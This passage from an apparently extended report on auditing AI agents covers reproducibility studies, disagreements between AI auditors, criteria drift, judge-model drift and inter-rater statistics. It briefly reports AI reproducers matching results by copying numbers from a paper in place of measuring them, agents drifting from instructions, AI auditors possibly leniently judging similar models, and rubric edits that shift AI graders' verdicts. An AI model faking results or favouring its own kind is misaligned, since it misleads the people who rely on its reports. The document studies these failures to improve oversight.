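Teams also need to break down their costs to make them comparable. The app test cost about $1,000, but the agent spent only $25 of that on building and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied. Another team whose app got a quick reply might have reported a far lower cost for an equally capable agent.

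Published logs let other people check the first team's claims and look for things it missed. This helps because a long task can produce hundreds of millions of tokens of logs, and no reading is sure to catch everything. Readers of these logs are in much the same position as the usability evaluators who watched videotapes, so they should expect to disagree.

Kirgis and colleagues, who include many of the same researchers, then applied this approach to AI research. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model usage. The papers' original authors graded the results as conference reviewers would, and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The team identified five failure modes from the logs: poor judgement about what makes research publishable, uncreative responses to flaws in the study design,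 failure to back out of dead ends, poor awareness of time and money, and drift away from instructions. Stronger models have appeared since, so the findings may already be out of date as a measure of what AI can do, but the way the team checked them is still of interest to auditors.

The team gave one of the two questions to a second agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in the company's own Codex software, and ran it once. They reported that this run reproduced nearly all of the failure modes, but the match depends on how broadly each failure is described. The original agents left more than half of their usage budget unspent, while the new one spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Both count as poor awareness of resources, but the second run would have contradicted a finding worded as "the agent stops with most of its budget unspent". This is the matching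 problem from usability research, and it gives auditors a reason to describe a finding specifically before anyone tries to reproduce it.

The check also used a different agent, but the same people read the logs. It is decent evidence that the failures weren't quirks of one model and its software, but it doesn't show whether a different team reading the original logs would have identified the same five failures. There is some reason to doubt that they would, since the coauthors themselves disagree about whether they saw a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an agent locked into its first idea. They also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent, and that they may have more readily spotted failures that fit this view. They released logs so that others could check, but withheld the detailed logs for the paper that was still unpublished,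 which the second agent worked on.

Before seeing any results, twelve collaborators wrote down what they expected, which is a step worth copying. Nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors, but the agents got past nearly all of them without help. Seven of eleven expected cherry-picked results, but the team found no sign of the agents hiding or misrepresenting experiments. These findings are more convincing because most of the group had predicted the opposite. An audit team could write a similar list in an hour on its first morning.

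### AI systems as auditors

Human audits are too expensive to repeat many times. AI auditors are cheaper, so researchers can run several on the same material, or run one several times, and count the differences.

*ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a repaired package with set-up instructions and a guide helps AI models reproduce machine-learning results. Four models tried to reproduce 1,029 results from 36 papers, each working from the originally released code and, in separate sessions, from the repaired package. The team ran the whole comparison three times. Because a model could match a number by copying it from the paper or measuring something else, an AI auditor read the code and logs behind every match and rejected those that the model hadn't properly measured. In the first round, two auditors, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude, judged the same matches.

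The table shows how many matches from the released code each auditor rejected in that round and how many percentage points the package added to each model's success rate. The "no auditor" column counts every match as a success.

| Model reproducing the results | Rejected by Codex | Rejected by Claude | Gain, no auditor | Gain, Codex | Gain, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63 of 805 | 41 of 805 | 16 | 20 | 19 |
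| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51 of 838 | 4 of 838 | 12 | 17 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 43 of 961 | 0 of 961 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 173 of 869 | 119 of 869 | 7 | 23 | 18 |

Codex rejected about twice as many of these matches as Claude, 330 against 164. The package helped all four models with either auditor, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that their conclusion is robust. It probably is, mainly because the package had already increased the number of matches for every model before any auditor looked at them. To reverse the result, an auditor would have had to reject far more matches from the package than from the released code, and both auditors rejected more from the released code.

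The size of the benefit is much less certain. For Opus 5, the gain is 6 points according to Codex and 3 according to Claude. So if two audit teams use different AI auditors, a reader might trust their agreement that one product is better than another, but should be more careful with claims about how much better.

Wang and colleagues also compared the auditors with two human reviewers. The reviewers checked 818 outcomes, including ones that neither auditor had flagged, and agreed that 39 were invalid. Codex missed 8 of the 39 and Claude missed 15, but each wrongly rejected only 4 of the 779 valid outcomes.

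A single AI auditor can also give different results when it repeats an audit. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) built an AI auditor that checks conference papers' code and decides which tables and figures need a clarification or repair from the authors. In three runs on the same 39 results, it flagged 22, 25 and 21.

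The runs could disagree a lot about individual results even though these totals look stable. If one run flags 22 of 39 results and another flags 25, they must share at least 8 and could share all 22, so the results flagged by both could be anywhere from 21% to 88% of those flagged by either. A repeatable count is useful to someone who wants to know roughly how much is wrong with a set of papers, but an author whose paper is flagged in one run and cleared in the next needs the individual findings to be repeatable. Anyone who reports repeated runs should therefore say which findings recurred.

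The information given to the auditor affected the results more than chance did. In the runs above, the auditor could read a checklist in which the papers' authors described what their code was meant to reproduce and what it couldn't. When Dong and colleagues left the checklist blank, the auditor flagged 28, 29 and 27 results, more than in any run with the checklist filled in. Some of the authors' explanations were presumably valid, such as having no right to share the data, but explanations can also persuade an auditor to drop a fair complaint. In an earlier test that Dong and colleagues cite, an AI assistant that checks papers against a conference checklist became more favourable when researchers rewrote the explanations but left the papers unchanged. Two teams with the same AI auditor could therefore get different results if only one of them has the developer's explanations.

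Even perfectly stable results may be worthless. Kong and Cao, whose automated website audit withheld its own scores, found an extreme case in an early test. They asked a small AI model to score the repetition and clarity of seven versions of a shopping page, some much more repetitive than others. The prompt included an example of the answer format, filled in with zeros and hundreds, and the model copied those numbers in all 77 runs. Whenever the researchers repeated a run with the randomness turned off, the output was identical to the last character, even though the scores did not reflect the page's content.

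Current models are far more capable than the small ones in that study, and few would fail so crudely, but the test is still a good one. Kong and Cao changed the thing they wanted to measure by known amounts and checked whether the scores changed accordingly. Repeating a measurement on an unchanged page could never have revealed the problem.

The study by Kirgis and colleagues had a subtler version of this problem. Their agents could ask an AI reviewer to assess each draft, and over fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance. The human experts also rejected the papers, but as the team points out, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

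### Sharing one automated auditor

If results vary between teams and between AI auditors, an obvious solution is for everyone to use the same auditor. Suppose regulators and retailers agree on one for customer-support agents and fix its model version, instructions and budget. Teams A and B would then differ only by chance in where they looked and what they counted as a problem. Their reports would overlap much more, and a buyer could directly compare the reports on two products.

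This would remove a source of confusion, but also the main way of noticing what the auditor misses. If both teams had used Claude on the 39 invalid outcomes in the *ReproBridge* study, each would have missed about 15, probably many of the same ones, and each might have taken the other's report as confirmation. People found the misses by going through the same outcomes independently.

Kong and Cao had a similar experience with the software that decides whether their audit may release a score. It passed a large set of tests and blocked all 16 faulty batches they had prepared. They later noticed that it never checked whether each answer came with enough evidence, and when they built 8 batches that lacked this evidence, it let all 8 through. Anyone using the earlier version would have had the same gap, and comparing results with other users would not have exposed it.

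The shared auditor may not even make products comparable, because it would have to make mistakes at about the same rate on each of them. The table above gives some reason to doubt that it does. Compared with Codex, Claude was most lenient towards the two newest Claude models. It rejected 4 of Sonnet 5's matches where Codex rejected 51, and none of Opus 5's where Codex rejected 43. The gap was proportionally much smaller for Gemini, where Claude rejected 119 and Codex 173. Perhaps AI auditors are more lenient towards models like themselves. But Claude was fairly strict with Sonnet 4.6, which is also a Claude model, and newer models may simply make mistakes that are harder to catch. Either way, a buyer who relied on Claude alone would be comparing models that had been judged with different degrees of leniency.

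A shared auditor still seems worth having for comparisons, as long as someone plants known faults in each product and measures how many it catches. Variety is more useful for discovering what is wrong with a product, and a second auditor of a different kind can add it with little extra effort. Codex missed 8 of 39 invalid outcomes and Claude missed 15. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 8% of the outcomes (8/39 × 15/39), so using both and following up anything that either one flagged would leave about 3 of the 39 undetected. If Claude missed everything that Codex missed, using both would still leave 8 undetected, no better than Codex alone. An organisation choosing a second auditor should therefore look at which faults it misses, as well as how many.

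## Criteria that change during the audit

A team can change its criteria partway through auditing an agent. Suppose that on the first day, the team decides to report every false statement the agent makes about refunds. By the fourth day, it has read several conversations in which the agent said nothing false but left customers thinking they had no options, and it starts reporting those too. The team then reports more problems in the second half of the audit than in the first, and readers might conclude that the agent got worse.

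Criteria drift occurs when auditors change their criteria because of what they see in the outputs they are judging. It is often a sign that they are learning something, but it makes their numbers hard to interpret unless they keep track of the changes.

### Grading before knowing the criteria

The term "criteria drift" comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), which presents EvalGen, a tool for developers who need to check many outputs from a language model. The developer starts with criteria in plain English, which the tool can suggest. For each criterion, EvalGen writes several possible automatic checks, some in code and some as instructions to another language model. Meanwhile, the developer marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that agree best with those marks.

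The researchers asked nine people who build software with language models to use EvalGen for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. Nearly all of them checked the output of a model that had to list up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets, without listing hashtags.

The participants' criteria changed as they graded. Some noticed a kind of bad output they hadn't thought of and wanted to add a criterion for it. Others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two people began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, both wanted to pass those in which most items were proper nouns. Another had to decide whether the model could list "Nike" when the tweet contained "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

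Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but also need to grade outputs to work out their criteria. The two participants who graded some outputs before choosing any criteria found the early grading very useful. A participant who hadn't done so said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

Trying to be consistent can hide changes in criteria. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to match earlier marks, without believing it was bad. If an audit team discourages its members from changing their minds, their grades may look reliable but no longer reflect what they think.

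Shankar and colleagues doubt that the participants would have settled on their criteria with a few more hours, because they were adapting the criteria to the outputs, and new outputs would presumably lead to new changes. They point out that courts also never finish working out their standards. A study of nine developers in sessions of about an hour can't show whether criteria would eventually stop changing. That seems likely for a narrow task such as listing names from tweets, and less likely for "harm to users", especially if the agent keeps changing.

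### Learning from the sample or fitting to it

Criteria can change during an audit without improving. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who assessed chatbots over several rounds grew more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate, and they often confused one criterion with another.

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) more systematically compared the criteria people write before and after they see outputs. They recruited five dietitians, five maths teachers, and ten people who had used the services of a dietitian or tutor. Each participant read a request for advice and wrote what a good answer should contain. They then read three answers from language models and revised their criteria or added new ones.

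Some of the later criteria were clearly useful. One answer about weight loss recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, so a dietitian added a criterion that ruled out both.

Other changes seem to reflect the answers participants had just read. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand before they saw any answers, and 4.2 on average afterwards. Their criteria about asking the user follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6. After reading an answer that opened by calling a breakfast cereal a poor choice, one dietitian added a criterion that answers should say this right away. The experts, the ordinary users and five language models that did the same exercise all started to favour features that these particular answers happened to have.

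Szymanski and colleagues compare criteria drift to overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training data and then does badly on other data. They ask how much apparent drift is really overfitting, but they can't tell from their study because they didn't test whether the later criteria gave more reliable scores. They recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any outputs, then review the outputs slowly for errors and omissions. This would suit an exploratory audit, because the team could later compare its revised criteria with its original ones.

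An audit team can also check each new criterion by asking why it matters. Suppose Team A adds "the agent apologises too often" after reading ten unusually apologetic conversations. If the team can't explain how excessive apologising harms customers without pointing to those ten conversations, it has probably fitted the criterion to the sample.

Some newer tools deliberately build criteria from examples. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) presents Attune, which uses a language model to compare records in pairs and derives criteria and scoring rules from the comparisons. Users can correct a score or edit a rule, and Attune then rescores the records. This helps auditors keep their earlier grades consistent with the current rules.

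Eight specialists in fields such as medicine, law and education tried Attune. They rarely returned to the criteria after first checking them. To see whether the scores matched their own judgement, each specialist marked 3 to 8 records. That sample is very small, and they chose the records while they were also shaping the criteria, so good agreement is weak evidence that the scores would match their judgement on records they hadn't read. An auditor who builds criteria this way still needs to test them on new records.

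### Clarifying, widening, replacing and adjusting

What a team should do about a change depends on what sort of change it is, which can be surprisingly hard to tell.

A team clarifies a criterion when it settles a case that the old wording left open, without changing what it wants to catch. Suppose Team A decides that "pressure" means repeating an offer after the customer has refused it. In the transcript where the agent offered a voucher three times instead of a refund, the customer ignored the voucher and asked about the refund again. Because they never refused the voucher, the new wording clears the agent. An auditor who had flagged the transcript could fairly object that the team has changed the rule.

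Widening a criterion means adding behaviours to it while keeping all the old ones. Team A does this when it adds harmful omissions to false statements. The wider criterion clearly covers an agent that doesn't tell a customer who has missed the deadline that they can complain. It is less clear whether it should cover an agent that gives only the date of the deadline to a customer who asked only for that. If that counts as a harmful omission, almost any short answer could, so the team also has to set a limit on the wider criterion. Teams can also narrow a criterion, as the two participants did when they changed theirs from requiring all proper nouns to requiring most.

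When a team replaces a criterion, it starts measuring something different, even if the number of flagged transcripts stays the same. Suppose Team A drops "the agent says something false" and adopts "a customer who follows the agent's advice loses money". If the agent says that a refund takes ten days when it takes three, the transcript meets the old criterion but probably not the new one. If the agent truthfully describes an expensive courier but doesn't mention the free one, the transcript meets only the new criterion. Each criterion might flag 10 of the same 60 transcripts, with only 4 flagged by both. A replacement should therefore get a new name as well as a new version number.

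Finally, someone may change a criterion to get the result they want. Suppose the retailer will launch the agent only if it makes false promises in fewer than 5% of test conversations, and Team A finds them in 4 of 60, or 6.7%. Someone then suggests ignoring false promises about refunds that staff check before paying, which would remove two cases and lower the rate to 3.3%. The suggestion may be reasonable, and Team B used the same argument to call such a promise a minor fault. But nobody can tell from the wording of the new rule whether the team adopted it because staff check the refunds or because the original rate was over the limit.

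Auditors may also be tempted to change criteria in ways that make a problem look more serious, since a serious problem attracts more attention than a clean report. Testing the new criteria on standard examples won't reliably catch a bad edit. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) shows that natural-looking edits to grading criteria can pass benchmark checks and still shift an AI system's verdicts on other material.

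Attune lets users choose the distribution of scores, and half of the eight specialists did so. This makes sense for a teacher who grades on a curve or a recruiter with a fixed number of interview slots. But three of the eight thought it could be objectionable in fields such as medical triage, where the severity of the cases should determine how many get each score. The same objection applies to audits, which are supposed to measure the share of conversations that fail.

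A team can protect itself by asking someone who hasn't seen the totals to decide on each proposed change. It can also publish the result under both versions of the criteria, in this case 6.7% and 3.3%, and let readers judge the argument for the change.

### Regrading the earlier transcripts

Suppose version 1 of Team A's criterion covers only false statements, and the team flags 6 of its first 60 transcripts (10%). It then widens the criterion to include harmful omissions and, under this version 2, flags 15 of the next 60 (25%). Anyone who saw only these totals would think the agent had become much worse.

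The team regrades the first 60 transcripts under version 2 and flags 13. So 7 of the 9 extra flags came from the new criterion, leaving 2 to explain. The difference between 13 and 15 flags is about 3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 8, so it could easily be due to chance. Even a larger difference might only mean that the team had tried harder questions in the second batch.

The team should also grade the second 60 under version 1. If it flags about 6, false statements were about as common in both batches. If it flags 12, false statements doubled, and the version 2 total stayed nearly the same only because there were fewer omissions.

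Regrading also helps show what sort of change the team made. If version 2 only widens version 1, the 13 transcripts it flags should include all 6 that version 1 flagged. If they include only 4 of those 6, the team has either dropped something from the criterion or changed its mind about some cases.

Graders shouldn't see the old verdicts, which could influence the new ones, and for the same reason should ideally get the two batches mixed together. It also helps to regrade some transcripts under version 1, because people's verdicts can change even when the criterion doesn't.

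In *RubricArmor* (2026), AI agents revise scoring criteria, and a reviewing agent compares an answer's grades under the old and new versions. A different grade doesn't show that the new criterion is better, so the reviewer has to check that a new failing grade follows from a justified change and that the revision doesn't exclude valid answers. The same checks could help human auditors.

Sometimes the old transcripts don't contain enough to apply the new criterion. While Team A was looking only for false statements, its testers may have ended a conversation as soon as the agent stated the deadline. The agent might have mentioned complaints in its next message, so flagging an omission would be unfair. The team should run such conversations again or leave them out of the comparison.

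### When an automated judge does the grading

A team can regrade 60 transcripts by hand, but for thousands it will probably use a language model as an automated judge. The first risk is that the judge won't follow the new criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of each criterion in an experiment on 1,000 health conversations, so every verdict should have flipped. Only 16.8% flipped in the tests with Gemma, and 32.2% in those with LLaMA. A small, old model wrote the reversed criteria, so some of them may have been faulty. Even so, the rates are low enough that a team should check by hand a sample of transcripts whose verdicts ought to change.

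The judge can also change while the criterion stays the same. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer models. The average mark changed in all five, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. One model also became unavailable partway through the study, so a team might not be able to go back to its old judge.

Comparing average scores can miss worse problems. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) found that an updated Mistral model gave 93% of research proposals the same score, though it still wrote specific comments about each one. They recommend recalibrating scores if the new judge is simply stricter or more lenient, rescoring the old material if it ranks outputs differently, and not using it if it can no longer tell good outputs from bad ones.

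When scores fall, a team needs to know whether the agent or the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of outputs that people have already graded and having the judge regularly rescore some of them. Since the outputs stay the same, the judge must have changed if its scores move away from the human grades. Li tested this in simulations in which a stricter prompt made the judge harsher. The method identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. In another test, with fewer fixed outputs and less frequent rescoring, it wrongly attributed the drop to the agent in 48 of 60 runs.

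A team needs more fixed outputs to detect smaller changes. In Sunkavalli's study, rescoring 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five changes, but detecting the smallest change required about 100.

The method also assumes that the human grades remain the right standard. Li warns that they may not, and in an exploratory audit they often won't. When Team A moves from version 1 to version 2, the human grades on its fixed outputs go out of date, so people have to regrade those outputs before the team can use them to check the judge again.

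### Exploring first and confirming afterwards

Freezing the criterion at the start would stop it from drifting, but the auditors would then have to ignore much of what they learned. It is better to let the criterion change during exploration and freeze it before a separate test:

1. **Explore freely.** Write down a starting criterion, then revise it whenever there is a good reason.
2. **Log every change.** Record the date, the old and new wording, the reason, and the transcript that prompted the change. Also record whether the person who proposed it knew how it would affect the totals.
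3. **Regrade earlier material.** Apply the current version to all the transcripts that the team wants to count or compare.
4. **Freeze the criterion.** At the same time, fix where the test conversations will come from, how many there will be, and how to treat unclear cases.
5. **Run a confirmatory test on fresh data.** Report the result whatever it is.

Suppose Team A notices during exploration that the agent promised a refund against policy in 3 of 40 runs, or 7.5%. The team freezes a criterion for such promises and draws 200 fresh refund requests at random from last month's customer messages. The agent makes such a promise in 9 of the 200 new runs. The team should report a rate of 4.5% for refund requests, with a 95% interval of about 2.4% to 8.3%.

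The auditors shouldn't report the 7.5% rate from the exploratory runs (3 false promises in 40). The sample is small, and it wasn't random, because the auditors probably tried similar requests once they had seen one false promise. They also defined a false promise partly from those 3 cases, so it is no surprise that the cases fit the definition. Combining these runs with the other 200 to get 12 of 240 would bring the same problems into the final figure.

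The auditors also picked this behaviour because it had turned up several times. Suppose they were watching for 20 unrelated problems, each of which occurs in 2% of runs. Any one of them has only about a 5% chance of appearing three or more times in 40 runs, but there is about a 61% chance that at least one of the 20 will. The team would naturally follow up that one, and its exploratory rate would be at least 7.5%, almost four times the true rate.

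Some of the fresh conversations will be hard to judge even under a frozen criterion. If the graders can't decide about 4 of the 200, the team could report 4.5% counting only the definite cases and 6.5% counting the unclear ones too. It should choose this reporting rule before the test, or it might be tempted to settle the unclear cases in whichever direction suits it.

Preregistration means recording hypotheses and a planned analysis before collecting the data. Zhang and Yang preregistered each of six stages separately. Before each stage, they stored digital fingerprints of their settings, prompts and analysis code, which would reveal any later edits. They also logged 17 amendments and published a table that marks each test as confirmatory or exploratory and includes the ones that failed. An audit team could do something similar by sending its frozen criterion and test plan to a third party.

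Sunkavalli's study shows why such a record is worth having. Sunkavalli had predicted that new model versions would mark more harshly or leniently than old ones but agree with human markers just as closely. In four of the five comparisons, agreement changed too, so Sunkavalli reported that the prediction had failed.

Another planned test suggested that the AI markers let their overall impression of an essay affect its separate scores at least as much as trained people do. A later check, which compared people and models on the same essays, suggested the opposite. Sunkavalli treats the question as open until someone runs a new preregistered test, and admits that the check might never have happened if the first result had been negative. Without the original plan, readers couldn't have known which of the two tests was planned.

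### When the team learns something after freezing

Freezing a criterion can force a team to keep counting under a rule that it knows is incomplete. Halfway through the 200 runs, for example, Team A may notice that the agent also misleads customers by saying that a refund "should be fine", which the frozen criterion doesn't cover. If criteria never fully settle, as Shankar and colleagues suspect, this could happen no matter when the team freezes them.

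The team can still log the new behaviour, finish the test under version 2, then write version 3 and test it on another fresh sample. It can also regrade the 200 transcripts under version 3 for a rough estimate of the new rate, but that estimate would be exploratory because the team drew on those transcripts to write version 3.

Zhang and Yang developed their rules for diagnosing a changed judge in much this way. They chose the thresholds after seeing some of their data, and disclosed this. They then froze the thresholds and applied them to two new pairs of models. The rules recommended recalibration for both pairs, and a larger test on one pair supported the diagnosis.

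The cost of another round depends mostly on the grading. Running 200 more conversations with a customer-support agent is cheap, but paying experts to grade them may not be, and in a ten-day audit there may be time for only one or two confirmatory tests. It makes sense to use those tests on the findings whose rates would affect a decision, and to report the rest as examples of what the agent can do. The team should also publish every frozen version of the criteria it tested. Otherwise it could report only the one with the most convenient result.

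A buyer can compare Team A's 4.5% with a rival agent's rate only if whoever tests the rival uses the same frozen version of the criteria on the same kind of requests.

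## Agreement between judges and audit trails in qualitative research

Two auditors can apply the same frozen criterion to the same transcript and label it differently. Researchers who study interviews, field notes and documents have dealt with this problem for decades. Some measure how often separate readers choose the same labels. Others think this is often the wrong test and instead keep records that let an outsider follow how they reached their conclusions.

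### Coding and codebooks

Qualitative researchers call this labelling "coding". They read their material and attach a short label, or code, to each relevant passage. An auditor might attach "repeats offer after refusal" to one of the agent's messages and "omits complaint route" to another. The auditor might later group several codes under a broader theme, such as "the agent wears customers down".

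McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019), in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, point out that people use "coding" to mean both interpreting material to develop new labels and applying existing ones. Exploratory auditors mostly develop labels in their early days with a system, and apply existing ones when they regrade old transcripts or run a confirmatory test. A measure of agreement suits applying labels much better than developing them.

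A codebook defines each code. For *Perceptions and Awareness of Healthcare Professionals Regarding FAIR Data Principles*, a study of data sharing in Saudi Arabia, the lead researcher developed 47 codes, each with a definition of 50 to 75 words, inclusion and exclusion rules, example quotations, and a place in a hierarchy. Team A's entry for "pressure" would start with the definition the team settled on earlier, an offer repeated after a refusal. It would include repeats in different words, and exclude cases where the customer ignored the offer or asked to hear it again. The exclusions are especially useful because they settle cases that people would otherwise argue about.

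The coders also need to label the same pieces of text. *Practical Strategies for Health Equity Researchers to Enhance Analytic Rigor* recommends that an experienced researcher mark the passages first, so that coders don't have to guess where each one starts and ends. In an audit of a customer-support agent, the unit could be a whole conversation or a single message. Most messages are greetings, order numbers and delivery dates, so two auditors who label messages will agree nearly all the time, even if they understand "pressure" very differently.

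The same guide describes the usual routine. Two or more people code about 10% to 25% of the material and compare their labels. If they disagree too often, the codebook may have vague definitions, missing codes or overlapping codes, or the coders may need more training. Once they agree well enough, they divide up the rest.

### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Suppose one auditor from each team reads the same 100 transcripts and flags those in which the agent pressures the customer:

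| | Team B's auditor flags | Team B's auditor clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A's auditor flags | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Team A's auditor clears | 6 | 80 | 86 |
| Total | 14 | 86 | 100 |

The two judges agree on 88 of the 100 transcripts. But they would often have agreed even if they had assigned their flags at random, because each of them clears most transcripts. The chance that both would flag a given transcript is 0.14 × 0.14, or about 2%, and the chance that both would clear it is 0.86 × 0.86, or about 74%. So they would agree about 76% of the time by chance.

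Cohen's kappa (κ), which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.88 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76), or about 0.50, so the auditors achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than chance would produce.

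Krippendorff's alpha (α) starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

When two people apply a yes-or-no label, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) simplifies alpha to α = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (n₀ × n₁), where d is the number of items they disagree about, n is the total number of labels they gave, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of each label. The two auditors gave 200 labels, of which 172 were "clear" and 28 were "flag", and they disagreed about 12 transcripts. Alpha is therefore 1 − (199 × 12) / (172 × 28), which is also about 0.50. In one of Krippendorff's examples, two observers agree on 6 of 10 items, but alpha is only 0.095.

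Alpha is more flexible than kappa because it allows any number of judges, missing labels, and scales on which some disagreements are worse than others. That makes it useful for severity ratings, where "minor" against "moderate" is a smaller disagreement than "minor" against "critical". The choice of scale can change the result, though. In another of Krippendorff's examples, four observers label 12 items from 1 to 5, with some labels missing. Alpha is 0.743 if every mismatch counts equally, and 0.815 if the labels are treated as ranks, so that smaller differences count for less.

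Those two values fall on either side of a common threshold. McDonald and colleagues report that, according to Krippendorff, it is customary to require an alpha of at least 0.800, and 0.667 is the lowest acceptable value even for tentative conclusions. The two auditors' 0.50 falls short of both. A popular scale by Landis and Koch labels 0.50 "moderate" agreement, but they called their divisions "clearly arbitrary", so the number is a better guide than the label.

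This kappa is also uncertain. With 100 transcripts, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 0.77, so the auditors might reach 0.667 on a larger sample, or do much worse. McDonald and colleagues suggest that researchers could choose a target in advance, justify it and even preregister it. An audit team could do this when it freezes its criterion.

### Why rare problems lower kappa

Kappa can fall even when the judges are just as careful. Suppose two auditors work independently, and each flags 90% of the transcripts that contain a certain problem and 5% of those that don't. If half of the transcripts contain the problem, the auditors agree about 86% of the time and kappa is about 0.72. If only 5% contain it, agreement rises to about 90%, but kappa falls to about 0.41. When a problem is rare, both auditors flag few transcripts, so chance alone produces most of their agreement and each disagreement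 lowers kappa more.

*Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding* (Halpin, 2024) lists low kappa despite high agreement among the ways the measure can mislead. Still, the lower kappa in the second case fairly warns a developer to trust those flags less. About 95% of each auditor's flags are correct in the first case, but only about 49% are in the second, because there are so many harmless transcripts that even a 5% error rate produces more false flags than real ones.

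The same effect makes a fixed threshold much stricter for rare problems. If each auditor flags half of 100 transcripts, they can disagree about 10 and still have a kappa of 0.80. If each flags 14, as in the table, they can disagree about only 4. A team could also raise its kappa by picking a sample with more problems in it, so it should say how it chose the sample. Kappas from two audits are comparable only if the problem was about equally common in both.

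Publishing the whole table lets readers see that when one auditor flags a transcript, the other does too only 57% of the time (8 of 14), whereas when one clears a transcript, the other does too 93% of the time (80 of 86). The committees in the NeurIPS experiments showed the same pattern, agreeing about most papers but not about which ones to accept.

The table would also show whether one auditor is consistently stricter, which kappa can hide. If all 12 disagreements went the same way, with Team A's auditor flagging 20 transcripts and Team B's flagging 8, kappa would rise slightly to 0.52 and alpha would stay at 0.50. Yet Team A's auditor would report that the agent pressures 20% of customers, while Team B's would report 8%.

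### How judges can agree and be wrong

Two judges can agree perfectly and both be wrong if they share a mistake. Suppose the retailer has extended its refund deadline from 14 days to 30, but both auditors have last year's policy. Whenever the agent wrongly tells a customer on day 20 that it is too late, both auditors clear the transcript, so their kappa could be 1 even though they both miss these errors.

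Judges can also agree because they have discussed their coding. In *Placement educators’ perspectives of international social work students’ sociopragmatic communication skills*, researchers compared their coding of 20 quotations at four levels of detail. They agreed on between 55% and 75% of the quotations before discussion, depending on the level, and on all of them afterwards. In a second round, after changes to the coding system, they agreed on at least 84% before discussion and on everything afterwards. Only the figures from before discussion measure how well the coding system works when people apply it separately. These are raw percentages, not corrected for chance.

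Virginia Tech's teaching page *Path A — Inter-Rater Reliability* advises researchers who want a reliability coefficient to set aside fresh material and code it separately before anyone discusses it. Researchers can still hold discussions, where they often discover problems with the codebook, but they shouldn't count the resulting agreement toward the coefficient.

The better argument does not always win when coders discuss their disagreements. *Navigating Consensus in Team-Based Qualitative Research* (Halpin, 2025) gives two examples from Halpin's own projects. In one, a medical illustrator and a senior researcher coded interviews with cancer patients together, and the illustrator often deferred to the researcher. In the other, team members from different disciplines gave way on one passage to win support on another, and they rarely wrote these trades down. An audit team with a senior partner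 and two new graduates could easily have the same trouble, and its final labels would still look unanimous.

People who have worked together for long enough may also share rules that they never put in the codebook. In the 2024 paper, Halpin distinguishes internal reliability, which is agreement among the people who wrote the codebook, from external reliability, which is agreement among any coders who use it. Halpin considers statistics inappropriate for researchers who seek only internal reliability, because they risk creating an illusion of rigour. This position seems too strict. If three members of Team A split 600 transcripts between them, they need to know whether the labels depend on who reads which transcript, even if nobody else ever uses their codebook. But a high kappa within Team A is no evidence that Team B would apply the same labels. To test that, Team A has to give its codebook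 to someone outside the team.

An agreement coefficient also applies to only one version of a codebook. For *Modeling immersion pathways in XR-based cultural heritage IP narrative experiences*, a study of virtual heritage tours, two coders separately coded 5 of 16 interviews and reached a kappa of 0.78. They then clarified several boundaries between codes and used the revised codebook on the remaining interviews. The revision probably improved the codebook, but the kappa of 0.78 measures agreement under the earlier version. Exploratory auditors, whose criteria change as they work, should measure agreement again after the last revision.

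Finally, a team that cares too much about agreement may choose codes that are easy to agree on. Two auditors will rarely disagree about whether the agent mentioned the refund deadline, but they will disagree much more often about whether it left the customer feeling that asking again was pointless, which may matter more. *Tied together like a woven hat*, a study of sobriety among Alaska Natives, raises the concern that insisting on very high reliability can reduce validity, especially in research meant to discover something new. The study required a kappa of 0.90 for its 25 broad categories but accepted 0.60 for the 220 narrower ones.

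### The dispute over whether to measure agreement

Supporters of agreement measures see them as a test of whether codes mean the same thing to other people. If only Team A can recognise "pressure" in a transcript, the retailer learns little about its agent from a finding that 14% of conversations contain pressure. *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research* (2020) acknowledges that some researchers consider agreement measures inappropriate, but argues that these measures can make an analysis more systematic and easier to communicate.

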